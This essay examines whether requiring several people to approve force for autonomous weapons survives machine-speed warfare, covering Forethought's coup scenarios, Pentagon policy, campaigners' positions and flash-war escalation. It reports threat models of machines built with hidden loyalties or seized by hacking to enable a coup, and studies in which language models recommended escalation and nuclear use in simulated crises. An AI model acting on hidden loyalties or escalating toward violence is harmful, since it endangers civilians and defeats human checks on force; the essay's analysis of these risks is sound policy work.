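# Machine-speed warfare and the requirement that several people approve the use of force

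## What it means to require several people's approval for force

Multi-party authorization is a rule under which an armed force may act only after a set number of separate people have approved. Banks use similar rules for large payments. Some writers on AI and political power want such a rule for automated forces, meaning drones, robots and missile batteries that can fight with few or no soldiers, so that no single leader can turn those forces on the public. The main objection is that getting approval from several people may take too long. A missile can cross a defended area in a minute or two, a swarm (many drones that coordinate with one another) can attack from several sides at once, and a rival that has taken people out of its own decisions can act before the approvers have met. On this view, a state with such a rule will either abandon it or lose wars.

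How widely the objection applies depends on what people are approving. Approving force can mean a parliament voting for a war or a lieutenant consenting to a single shot.

### Why rulers have needed soldiers

A ruler who wants to arrest a parliament or clear a square needs other people to carry out the order, and they can refuse, stall, leak the plan or change sides. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, bases its case for multi-party authorization on this dependence. It notes that even dictators rely on others to stay in power, and that soldiers have often refused to help in coups. This check has never been fully reliable. Military and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Plotters still needed some soldiers to cooperate, but historically a few battalions have been enough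 where they could keep other units from intervening.

An army of machines might remove even that need. In one of the report's scenarios, tension with a rival power is rising and military officials buy AI-controlled robots to replace soldiers. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, presses for robots that obey the head of state's orders. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first when the two conflict. In some circumstances the robots will then carry out illegal orders, including orders that help a coup. Haste and a vague specification can therefore make a coup possible even if nobody planned one at the start.

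Forethought also describes dangers that a rule about approvers would do little to prevent. A developer could build machines with a hidden loyalty, or someone with exclusive access to powerful hacking tools could seize machines already in service. Neither kind of attacker would wait for valid approvals. For those cases, Forethought recommends other measures, such as several independent suppliers and a hard-coded off-switch. Multi-party authorization deals with the narrower problem of a lawful commander whose obedient machines work as intended.

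### Forethought's two designs

The proposal starts from the principle that no one person should control too many fully autonomous weapons, and sketches two ways to ensure this.

One way to require several people's approval is to divide the weapons among many officers. The existing chain of command stays, each junior officer commands a small group of machines, and a general who wants a large force has to go through those officers. This restores the old dependence on soldiers, but on fewer of them. How many depends on how many machines each officer commands, which the proposal does not specify. If a state has 10,000 drones, an order to use them all requires the cooperation of 500 officers if each commands 20 drones, but only ten if each commands 1,000.

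The other design keeps weapons in large groups so that they can coordinate in combat, but requires several people to approve a group's orders before they take effect. Larger changes in strategic objectives could need more approvers, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders. This design can involve very few people, so it matters a great deal who they are.

The designs also fail differently under time pressure. Officers with their own small groups can each react immediately to what is in front of them, but a large coordinated attack takes many conversations. A jointly controlled group has to wait for the approvals, but can then strike together at full speed.

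Forethought proposes all this tentatively, along with a more speculative ban on autonomous weapons firing at a state's own citizens. The report doesn't specify the number of approvers or discuss response time. It does include much of the case against its own proposals. Forethought expects militaries to face strong competitive pressure to automate, which could easily lead to rushed adoption without adequate safeguards. It expects less scrutiny in a crisis, when war or the threat of war could speed up deployment and heads of state might use emergency powers to bring in AI systems with minimal oversight. It also concedes that overly cautious rules may have major drawbacks, which makes the rules easier for a power-seeking leader to remove.

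None of this refutes the proposal, which is to build the safeguards early and keep their burden low, so that a leader finds it hard to justify removing them. But the proposal doesn't address response time, and that omission is more serious than it looks. An approval rule that slows a country's defence gives a leader a respectable reason to suspend it, and that leader may be the one the rule was meant to restrain.

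### Weapons, loops and votes

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US Defense Department adopted a similar definition in 2012 in Directive 3000.09, as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. The definition does not specify who activates the weapon or how many people must agree first.

Writers on these weapons usually sort them by the human's place in the "loop" of detecting, deciding and firing. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon can attack without approval, but a person can watch and stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves attacks or watches to stop them. These labels describe how closely someone controls each attack, whereas multi-party authorization concerns how many people must approve the use of force. A gun that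 fires only when one sergeant presses a button has a human in the loop but needs no second approver. If five officials jointly release a swarm that nobody then watches, the human is out of the loop despite the five approvals.

US policy illustrates the gap. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, pointed out that the 2012 directive did not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop. It required a senior review before development, with some exemptions. The directive also calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to define it in a draft law in June 2026. Under the draft, operators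 must be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or shut it down, and take manual control, and the system must keep records of how it chose targets. These requirements roughly describe a human on the loop, and none of them depends on how many people are involved.

Machine speed is a pace of detecting, deciding and firing too fast for a person to judge each act, though the boundary is blurry. An article in The Cove, an Australian Army publication, discusses what standard should bind a commander when the whole process takes under 90 seconds and an AI system has written the recommendation. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 questioned whether a person who has time to approve a recommendation also has time to check it. Extra approvers may not help much, because three officers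 who read the same machine-written recommendation in the same minute have not made three independent judgments.

A k-of-n rule requires approval from any k of n approvers, such as three of five. Raising k makes misuse harder, but it also makes it harder to get enough approvals in time. As a hypothetical example, suppose each of five approvers independently has a 90% chance of answering in time. The chance that at least three answer is about 99%, compared with 90% for a lone approver, but the chance that all five answer is only 59%. Now suppose each approver independently has a 30% chance of going along with an unlawful order. The order would be approved 30% of the time with a lone approver, about 16% of the time under a three-of-five rule, and about 0.2% of the time if all five must approve.

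So enough approvers can be easier to reach at short notice under a rule with spare approvers than under a rule with only one, but nobody gets more time to think. The second calculation also depends heavily on the approvers deciding independently. If the leader appoints all five and can dismiss any of them, they will tend to give the same answer, and the 16% rises back towards 30%, or past it.

That is why some versions of the proposal ask for a distributed veto, in which several people or bodies who do not answer to one another can each block a use of force. No single approver has a veto under a three-of-five rule, but the court in Forethought's second design would. A supplier can have something close to a veto, at least over its own product. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic rejected contract changes that removed safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and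 domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented coercive actions. Forethought had counted contract terms among the safeguards that governments could not remove unilaterally. One dispute is weak evidence, but it suggests that a veto holder also needs protection from whoever it blocks.

The last term is standing authorization, which is approval given in advance for a class of actions within set limits of place, time, target and number. Several people might agree on Monday that a battery may shoot down any missile within 30 kilometres of a port until Sunday, using no more than 40 interceptors. The battery could then fire on Thursday night without further approval.

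### Four things an approval can attach to

An approval can apply to a decision to go to war, start an operation, activate a weapon in an area, or fire a single shot. An imaginary battery of interceptor missiles that guards a port can serve as an example.

Deciding to go to war usually takes days or weeks, and if the enemy strikes first there is little to debate. Requiring both a cabinet and a legislature to consent barely weakens the port's defence, provided the battery may defend itself in the meantime. At this level, the speed objection is strong only for a state that wants to strike by surprise, since delay and leaks could spoil the plan.

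Starting an operation might mean moving the battery to the port, or sending drones against the launchers that threaten it. The move takes hours, so approvers can deliberate while the crews pack. A strike leaves less time, because mobile launchers may leave within half an hour and a slow approval then loses the chance to hit them. That is a loss, and perhaps a large one over a long campaign, but it is less serious than losing the port.

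Activation is when the crew switches the battery to automatic fire within a defined zone. Three officers can confer by telephone before activation if they have a few hours' warning, but if an attack comes without warning while the battery is off, the first salvo will land. A sensible commander will therefore want to keep the battery on all the time under a standing authorization. The drawback is that the approvers must decide before anyone knows whether the next object on the radar will be a missile or an airliner off course.

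Approval can also be required for each shot. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second and appears on radar 27 kilometres away arrives in 90 seconds. If detection and the interceptor's flight take half of that, people have 45 seconds to decide. One operator could confirm the shot in that time, and perhaps three could. But if thirty missiles arrive together in a saturation attack (more incoming weapons than the defender can handle one by one), the crew has a second and a half for each. That is too short for even one person to approve each shot, so at this level the speed objection applies to any human approval, not just approval by several people.

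The danger of a coup does not rise with the speed of the decision. Armed drones sent into the capital would be far more useful for seizing a government than a battery that can only hit things in the air above a harbour, and the order to send them starts an operation. Forethought's references to "orders" and changes in "strategic objectives" fit the slower decisions better than single shots, though Forethought never specifies the level. If the requirement is meant for operations and activations, much of the speed objection does not apply to it.

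Some drones can be used both to intercept other drones and to attack crowds. Approving an operation is also hard to separate from directing it during a battle. If a swarm finds its target gone, it needs new instructions within minutes, and somebody must decide whether those count as part of the approved operation or as a new one. Whoever decides this holds much of the power that requiring several approvals was meant to divide.

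### Automated forces in late 2026

The army of robots in Forethought's scenarios does not exist yet, but the United States is spending and reorganising in that direction. On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command with a target start date of October 1, 2027, according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Vincent also describes severe bottlenecks in buying and deploying drones, and notes that drone swarms already appear in the wars in the Middle East and Ukraine, though reports of "swarms" don't establish how far the drones choose their own targets. The Pentagon, now called the War Department, has published an AI strategy that includes AI-powered swarms and software agents for managing battles. MeriTalk reported a budget proposal that sets aside $54 billion for "autonomous and remotely operated systems", which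 include both weapons that need a pilot and weapons that don't. In June, President Trump ordered a rewrite of the rules in Directive 3000.09, and a week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth with concerns about any revision that compresses testing or curtails human judgement (Gallego, 2026). United Nations talks on autonomous weapons ended in November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, and *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the 128 countries involved will keep talking until 2028.

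### Where people disagree

People who take the time problem seriously hold roughly three positions. Some think that a state with many approvers will have to drop the rule or lose to a state with few. Others want a person to approve every use of lethal force and accept that this will sometimes mean losing a battle. A third group would have several people approve limits in advance and would add a defensive exemption, so that intercepting incoming weapons would not need the approvals required for other uses of force.

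The disagreement is partly about which military decisions need machine speed, and whether faster decisions and full automation win wars or only engagements. It is also about whether a state can govern force at home separately from force abroad. If it can, it could keep many vetoes over force at home and few over force abroad, but the same machines may serve both purposes. How foreign threats and wars have affected restraints on force in the past also matters, because a rule that lapses in every emergency can't protect people from a leader who can declare an emergency. All three positions also depend on a guess about whether rivals will automate fully, hold back for their own reasons, or agree to limits that others can check.

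## The case that many approvals lose wars

Most people who argue that human approval loses wars have a single approver in mind, someone who must consent before a weapon fires. If one person is too slow, three will rarely be faster, so the argument carries over to multi-party authorization. In its strongest form it has five premises:

1. Attacks now unfold faster than people can approve a response.
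2. The faster side wins.
3. At least one rival will take its people out of the loop.
4. A state that doesn't follow will lose a war to that rival or give in to its threats.
5. The state will therefore drop its approval rule, or keep the rule and fall.

A May 2026 opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, a national security website, comes close to asserting all five premises, but its author limits the claim to "a specific class of decisions" and rejects full autonomy for machines that people have no good reason to trust. Other officials and writers assert one or two of the premises and imply the rest.

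### Attacks faster than approval

Premise 1 is easiest to support in air defence. In August 2025 Lt. Gen. Sean Gainey, head of the US Army's Space and Missile Defense Command, said that future defences should identify a threat and then "auto-select the right interceptor". He added, "We will push the boundaries on that, because we have to." Defense One, which reported his remarks in *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says*, took him to mean defences that can destroy drones without involving a person. But his quoted words don't rule out human approval, since a machine can choose an interceptor and still wait for someone to release it. Gainey expected swarms to outgrow current defences soon, but he ranked more sensors, intelligence and people ahead of autonomy as remedies.

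For decades, the US Navy's Phalanx gun has used radar to detect fast incoming objects and fire at them without human permission. Supporters of premise 1 can cite it as a case in which a military that values human control gave up approval of each shot.

The Cipher Brief essay starts with cyberattacks, citing the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first known attack that exploits it. That time fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. The tracker's projection for 2028 is one minute. The author argues that if attackers need minutes and every repair waits for a human reviewer, the review can become "the step that ensures we lose". Repairing one's own software is not a use of force, so this supports premise 1 only by analogy, but it shows how quickly the time for deliberation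 can shrink.

The same author also argues that people who approve machine-made decisions too quickly to check them add delay without protection, which may be a more damaging objection to rules with many approvers. One of the essay's examples is a Microsoft programme that ProPublica reported on in 2025. Engineers in China maintained US government cloud systems, and because Pentagon rules restricted foreigners' access, Microsoft hired American "digital escorts" to enter the engineers' changes. The escorts often entered changes they didn't understand. Two more escorts with the same training would have taken more time and probably caught little.

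### Why the faster side is supposed to win

The theory behind premise 2 usually comes from Colonel John Boyd, an American officer who described combat as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, called the OODA loop. A side that completes the cycle faster can change the situation before its opponent has reacted to the last change. Machines can cut the time spent observing and orienting to almost nothing. If a person still makes the decision, deciding then takes up most of the cycle, which is why the Cipher Brief author calls the human "the limitation".

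Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, made the case most bluntly in December 2023. "If the human is in the loop, you will lose," he told a defence forum, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success*. Kendall would let people watch the AI, but he thought that a side whose people tried to intervene would also lose. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had just briefed him on contests between human and AI fighter pilots in which the AI "wins routinely", as Breaking Defense reported. He said the best human pilot takes a few tenths of a second to act, while the AI takes a microsecond. This evidence is about close-range air combat, but Premise 2 is about wars, which also depend on production, supply and political will.

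The term "hyperwar" often comes up in this literature. Amir Husain, who runs an AI company, and John Allen, a retired Marine general, write in *When machines will do the planning, executing, and adapting* that it dates from the Second World War, when it referred to a global war with many theatres at once. They gave the word its present meaning in "On Hyperwar", a 2017 article in the US Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings*. They used it to mean conflict in which human decision-making is almost entirely absent from the OODA loop, so that each cycle takes almost no time. People set the broad aims, and machines do the planning and fighting. Husain has a commercial interest in this forecast because he sells AI systems, but he also sees risks in removing people too quickly. In an interview for C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled machine-waged future of conflict* (2017), he warned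 that too little human control too soon would compromise safety, and that too much would leave a force exposed to enemies with faster loops.

"Battlefield singularity" comes from Chinese military writing. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017) surveyed the Chinese military's views on AI and found that some of its thinkers expected a point at which the human mind could no longer keep up with combat. Commanders would keep ultimate authority but take no part in individual decisions. Under either term, people would still set the aims of a war, and a state could require several of them to agree on those aims.

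Some writers who accept premise 2 want to reorganise human control rather than end it. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, expects differences in decision-making ability, including speed, to "prove to be decisive". But she recommends moving people in and out of the loop as the tempo and the risk of escalation change.

### What rivals might do, and what would follow

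Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary who helped bring AI into the military, posed premise 3 as a question when he asked how the United States would respond "if our competitors go to Terminators" and the machines' decisions were bad but faster. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, quoted him in an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez. Work worried that speed might beat good judgement, but he didn't conclude that the United States should copy such a rival. *The Pentagon's 'Terminator Conundrum'* (Perlongo, 2016) excerpts an interview in which he insisted that "there will always be a man in the loop" when lives are at stake. Breaking Defense (2019) reported his argument that the US military would have no interest in unleashing an unsupervised killing machine.

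Kendall was more willing to make a forecast. In 2016, as the Pentagon's top weapons buyer, he described an Israeli experiment in which a tank detected incoming fire, aimed its gun at the target and waited for a person to pull the trigger. He said automating that last step would take "nothing". "Others are going to do it," he said, and a United States that held back would have "a fundamental disadvantage", according to Breaking Defense's *Should US Unleash War Robots?* (2016). A Pentagon spokesman then said Kendall had not suggested any change of policy.

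There is less evidence about what rivals intend. The Cipher Brief author writes that adversaries are moving toward machine speed faster than the United States, but names no country or weapon as evidence, and elsewhere says only that they "may not accept the same ceiling". Kania found that Chinese military thinkers openly discussed taking people out of the loop. She still thought the Chinese military was unlikely to move to full autonomy soon, partly because it tends to centralise control and its leaders may be as reluctant to delegate to machines as to subordinates.

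The Cipher Brief essay also puts premise 4 most starkly, arguing that full human control against an adversary at machine speed "guarantees we lose before we ...". A state might also give in without a war. Husain noted that deterrence rests on calculations such as how many missiles a defence can intercept, and that AI in the missiles or the defences will change the results. If a rival thinks it can break through before the approvers answer, it may start making demands, and a government that agrees may accept them.

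For premise 5, Scharre describes an "arms race in speed", in which each military automates further because others have, even if uncomfortable doing so. He compares this to high-frequency trading, where algorithms act within milliseconds and nobody can intervene in time. He considers such a race dangerous, but he also expects the shift to take decades and thinks militaries have choices about how to automate.

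Premise 5 could come true even if premises 2 and 4 are false, because leaders only have to believe them. A government that wrongly thinks requiring several approvals will make it lose the war has the same reason to suspend the rule as one that is right.

### Too many targets, and weapons that cannot ask

A defender may have enough time to judge any one target but not all of them. Suppose 3,000 drones arrive over ten minutes and a person needs 20 seconds to judge each one. One person would need almost 17 hours. Finishing in ten minutes would take 100 people working without a pause, or 300 if each target needs three approvals. The attacker can double the number of people needed by building another 3,000 cheap drones.

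Husain and Allen argue more generally that people can make only so many decisions before they need rest, whereas a military can copy decision-making software almost without limit. Scharre adds that armies have squads, platoons and companies largely because no commander can direct 10,000 soldiers one by one. A swarm of drones might coordinate without those layers, attack from several directions and adjust as the enemy moves. Separate approval for each target would disrupt much of this, because a delay for one drone changes what the others should do. Scharre was describing the future. He said the drones in Ukraine are mostly remotely controlled and don't really work together.

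The argument from numbers is effective against approving targets one at a time but much weaker against approving an attack as a whole. Three people can approve a strike on 3,000 targets about as quickly as a strike on one, though they will know far less about each target.

Requiring approval also makes weapons vulnerable to jamming, because the approval usually has to reach them by radio and the enemy can block the signal. Husain and Allen list jamming among the weaknesses of remotely piloted drones, along with signal delays that make high-speed air combat difficult. A drone that loses contact can turn back, carry on under its last instructions or choose a target itself. If every attack needs fresh approval, the drone has to hold its fire, so the enemy can prevent an attack by jamming the signal. Lost contact can prevent an attack even when there is plenty of time to approve it. An underwater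 drone on a week-long patrol, for example, may be out of contact for days.

Extra approvers can make jamming more effective, depending on how their approvals are sent. If they meet at one headquarters and send a single order, the enemy still has one link to attack. But if the weapon needs a separate coded approval from each of three sites, and each message independently has an 80% chance of arriving, all three will arrive only about half the time. Approving the attack before launch avoids the problem, but the approvers then have to rely on older information.

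### Which premises are facts and which are forecasts

Premise 1 is factual, and analysts can check it for each kind of mission by comparing how long the attack takes with how long approval takes. Premise 2 is partly extrapolation when applied to fully automated wars, because nobody has fought one. Premise 3 is a prediction about how a foreign government would behave, and Premise 5 is a prediction about how one's own government would behave. Premise 4 combines a military judgement about whether the slower force would lose with a prediction about whether its leaders would yield to threats.

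The argument also works only if the premises are true of the same decisions. Gainey was talking about shooting down drones and missiles, and Kendall about air combat and a tank returning fire, which are all decisions about single shots or short engagements. Premise 1 counts against a rule about starting operations only if it is also true of the decision to start one. The hyperwar writers Husain and Allen do go this far. They expect machines to supply "tactical, operational, and strategic decision-making", and if they are right about operational and strategic decisions, much less of the rule can be kept.

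### The objection in Pentagon policy

The Department of War's AI strategy (2026), a memorandum of January 9, uses the language of premise 2. It says that military AI will be a race "and therefore speed wins", and it requires officials to treat slowness as a bigger danger than "imperfect alignment". Alignment here presumably means how reliably an AI system does what people intend.

Most of this concerns how fast the Pentagon adopts AI. The strategy calls for measuring deployment speed and for getting the latest commercial models to the forces within 30 days of public release. A military could do both and still require three people to approve a strike. The project closest to the use of force, Agent Network, is meant to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to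 striking it. The memorandum does not order the military to remove people from decisions to use force.

It bears more directly on premise 5. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war", and a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive requirements that are not in statute. The barriers he lists include testing, certification and contracting rules, along with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". If multi-party authorization were only Pentagon policy, officials could try to treat it as a barrier. Putting the rule in statute would at least prevent the board from waiving it.

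In September, Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November 30 memo under which the project's leaders were to send guidance to the forces by December 4 and confer with Congress on the command's proposed powers by December 31. The Pentagon plans to send President Trump its choice of commander by January 7, 2027.

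The command's approved mission is to build and sustain affordable unmanned forces quickly, which is closer to the argument from numbers than to the argument from speed. The mission statement includes nothing about removing approvals. But the plan would put scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters, whereas Forethought's first design divides the machines among many officers. How much the two conflict depends on whether the new command will direct drones in combat or mainly supply them to others.

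A new combatant command needs authorization from Congress, as Vincent notes. According to the memo, if Congress does not pass the legislation, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

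## The case for human approval of every use of lethal force

Opponents of autonomous weapons can accept that machines fight faster than people can think and still want people to decide. If a battle can grow within seconds, a mistake can grow just as quickly, and waiting for human approval gives someone a chance to notice it. Many opponents also think that a machine should never choose whom to kill, even if following this rule sometimes means losing a battle. But the best-known campaigners do not ask for human approval of every shot.

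### What the campaigners ask for

Human Rights Watch (2013) took the strictest position, that only a person should decide to use lethal force against another person. In 2012 it had co-founded the Stop Killer Robots campaign, which had more than 270 member organisations by 2024, according to Human Rights Watch (2024).

Stop Killer Robots now wants a treaty that would ban two kinds of weapons. The first is autonomous weapons that don't allow "meaningful human control", such as those whose operating area nobody can limit or whose type of target could change during an operation without human approval. The second is weapons that use sensors to target people, even under human control. Other autonomous weapons would remain legal if their users understood the weapon and the place where they used it.

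*Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (Docherty, 2020), a paper for the campaign, explains what makes control meaningful. Operators need to know what a weapon might attack and have enough time to deliberate, so turning it on is not enough. The weapon should be predictable, let people intervene after activation, and operate only within limits of place, time and target. The demand for time to deliberate conflicts directly with the idea of hyperwar.

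Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) adds a moral argument, unrelated to speed, that a machine can't understand what it means to end a life, so letting it select people reduces them to data points. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to insist on human decisions even if machines make fewer mistakes, but it probably won't persuade people who think losing a war would be worse.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users can't predict and explain. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) would limit the rest to targets that are military by nature, in places without civilians, and would cap the duration, area and number of attacks. People would have to supervise the weapons as far as feasible. The ICRC reasons that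 users don't know exactly what such a weapon will hit or when, so they have to judge every possible strike before activating it. A warship is military by nature, so these rules seem to let a weapon sink one, with its crew, without a person approving that strike.

All three organisations would probably permit automatic defence against missiles. Docherty says that a treaty would be unlikely to restrict Israel's Iron Dome or the US Phalanx gun, because they work within tight limits, target munitions and allow human override. Docherty works for Human Rights Watch, which supports the campaign's treaty, so this is presumably the position of both organisations. The ICRC is less explicit. It describes supervised anti-missile guns as an existing practice, and in its *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* it accepts that the law does not always require direct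 human control of a weapon at every stage. But its condition that no civilians be present is easier to meet for a ship at sea than for a battery protecting a city.

Standing authorizations are a harder case. Human Rights Watch (2025) agreed that human control need not be absolute, but said people should exercise it at the time of an attack, "not long before". A limit that approvers set on Monday may no longer suit the situation on Thursday. Human Rights Watch was concerned with weighing harm to civilians against military gain, which is usually simpler for an incoming missile than for a target on the ground.

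In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US policy group, proposed a law that comes closer to requiring approval of each attack. It would give a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. The law would exempt time-critical defences and let operational commanders waive the requirement. The group argues that people who only supervise fast machines end up approving their decisions without scrutiny. Five seconds gives a person time to refuse, but rarely to check anything first. The law would also be a weak restraint on a leader whom the commanders obey, because they could waive the requirement.

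### How a clash could grow

Human Rights Watch warned in 2024 that the speed of autonomous weapons could make conflicts "spiral rapidly out of control", and the ICRC also lists escalation among the dangers. Suppose two rival navies have armed drones patrolling the same strait. One navy's drone mistakes a rival drone's turn for an attack and fires. The rival's drones detect the shot and destroy the drone that fired it. The first navy's software has no record of its own mistake, so it registers an unprovoked attack and strikes the ship that launched the rival drones. Both systems have followed the reasonable rule of answering an attack, and a battle has started without anyone deciding to start it.

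Such a spiral occurs when each side answers with more force than it has just received, whether the replies are fast or slow. If each reply is 1.2 times as large as the last, the thirtieth is about 240 times as large as the first shot, while at 0.8 times the exchange dies out. Speed determines how long people have to notice the escalation. At one reply an hour, thirty replies take more than a day, which gives the two governments time to telephone each other, but at one every ten seconds they take five minutes.

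When automated systems on two sides return each other's fire, requiring human approval could slow the replies, and the approver could also choose a smaller reply or none. If each side fires only in response to the other, the exchange slows even when only one side waits for a person, though a real enemy might keep firing without waiting for a reply.

### The flash crash

Paul Scharre calls a conflict that escalates this way a "flash war", after the stock-market "flash crash" of May 6, 2010. According to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, the Dow Jones index fell by more than 9% in five minutes, with about $1 trillion in losses. A large sale of futures contracts set off high-frequency trading programs, which rapidly sold to one another as prices fell. Although selling was sensible for each program, the combined effect was disastrous for the market. Human investors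 then made the fall worse by selling too, which suggests that people are not always a calming influence.

A pause in trading helped to end the 2010 flash crash. US regulators found in their joint report that an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange had stopped trading in the main futures contract for five seconds, after which its price steadied and began to recover. After the 1987 crash, stock exchanges had introduced "circuit breakers" that could halt the whole market, and after 2010 they added breakers for individual shares.

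A financial exchange can halt all trading at once. In the interview with Rodriguez, Scharre said that war has no good equivalent, because there is no way to "call timeout". Two armies have no shared authority that can impose a halt, and if one stops, the other may keep shooting.

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law essay proposes a military circuit breaker. A treaty would define a measure of escalation, based on factors such as the number of combatants and the spread of the fighting. If the measure rose too fast, AI systems on every side would pause or reduce offensive action while their sensors kept working. Each side would have to trust, in the middle of a battle, that the enemy's systems were doing the same.

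The comparison with markets has limits, partly because sunk ships can't be recovered within the hour the way share prices can. But physical forces are also slower than trades, since ships have to sail and launchers have to reload. Scharre expects AI adoption to be fastest and most dangerous in cyberwarfare, which already moves at machine speed. A flash war that starts there could still draw in physical forces if they respond automatically.

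### Evidence from games

Nobody has observed a flash war, so researchers have relied on games. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, describes a wargame about a future confrontation in East Asia. Human players commanded forces with many autonomous systems and could change how much autonomy those systems had. Some players used the settings to signal resolve. The systems' speed led to escalation that the players had not intended. The researchers concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at reading signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis. A single exercise can illustrate how escalation might happen, but it can't be used to estimate how often it would.

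Later studies used language models as decision-makers or advisers. In 2025, Jensen and colleagues gave seven models about 400 foreign-policy scenarios. Some models, including Qwen2 72B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, recommended escalation significantly more often than others, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. This suggests that the tendency to recommend escalation depends on the model and isn't a fixed property of AI.

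For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 simulated nuclear crises against one another. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

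These results are a good reason not to give such models control of weapons, but a weak basis for predicting wars. The researchers wrote the scenarios and the list of possible actions, and a model may behave differently when it takes the situation for a game. Developers have since replaced all the models named here. The deadlines in Payne's games limited the number of turns, so the games did not test combat at machine speed. None of these games ran the same fast-moving crisis many times with and without human approval, which researchers would have to do to find out how much that approval helps.

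### Petrov's false alarm

The usual example of the value of human judgement is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel on duty in an early-warning bunker in 1983. His screen indicated that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. According to Rodriguez, protocol required him to report an attack to his superiors, who would almost certainly have retaliated. Petrov reasoned that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles and correctly decided that the alarm was false.

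Scharre doubts that software could reliably do the same. Developers have no good training data for a surprise nuclear attack and can't test a system on real ones, so if a program reported a 70% chance of attack, its users couldn't check the figure. He also describes VRYAN, a Soviet system from the 1980s for predicting an American attack. KGB officers had incentives to send it reports, and much of what they sent was worthless. People supplied that bad data, so human involvement doesn't guarantee good information either.

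Petrov's case shows that a person can reject a false alarm for reasons that a machine lacks, but not that most people would. Another officer might have followed protocol, and Petrov's superiors might have found the error themselves.

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a case in which human judgement failed. Ramos led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009 and authorized it to fire after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. The platoon attacked the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. More approvers might not have prevented this mistake, because they would have relied on the same reports. Ramos still wants people to make such decisions in close ground combat, with AI to point out contradictions, but concedes that autonomous weapons may work in the open ocean or at high altitude.

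### Whether a pause invites attack

A delay meant to prevent accidental war could give states a reason to attack deliberately. Suppose a state needs 30 minutes to approve a counterattack and its enemy can destroy most of its drones in 20. In a crisis, the enemy has a reason to strike first, and the state has a reason to strike before it loses its drones. On this view, a state that can retaliate immediately is safer because nobody expects to gain from a surprise attack on it.

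One answer is that the pause need not apply to interception. The campaigners would probably let a battery shoot down incoming missiles automatically, so the state would have to wait only before striking back. Waiting is much less risky if enough of its forces can survive the first strike, and governments can make that more likely by hiding, moving or dispersing them. Automatic retaliation is also dangerous, because a false alarm could start the war it was meant to deter.

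The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law essay concedes that a circuit breaker could favour an aggressor who stays below its threshold. It suggests measuring escalation more sensitively and letting defenders respond proportionally. It also accepts that defenders might suffer short-term tactical defeats in exchange for a lower risk of a wider war. That may be acceptable to a large country that can retake lost ground, but a small country that an enemy could occupy in a day has much less reason to accept it, unless allies can reverse the occupation.

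### From one approver to several

These arguments support requiring a responsible human, and one may be enough. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the Geneva talks, endorses oversight by a "responsible chain of command" so that "a human" can assess whether an attack is lawful and ethical. It does not propose a second approver. A second person might catch a false alarm that the first had missed, though less often if both see the same data.

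The case for several approvers depends on a different premise, that the approver may be the danger. A president who orders drones to fire on protesters, knowing exactly what they will do, is exercising human control. A rule against accidental or thoughtless killing does not stop such an order, because the rule leaves the decision to the president. Stopping it requires at least one other person who can refuse and whom the president cannot replace at will.

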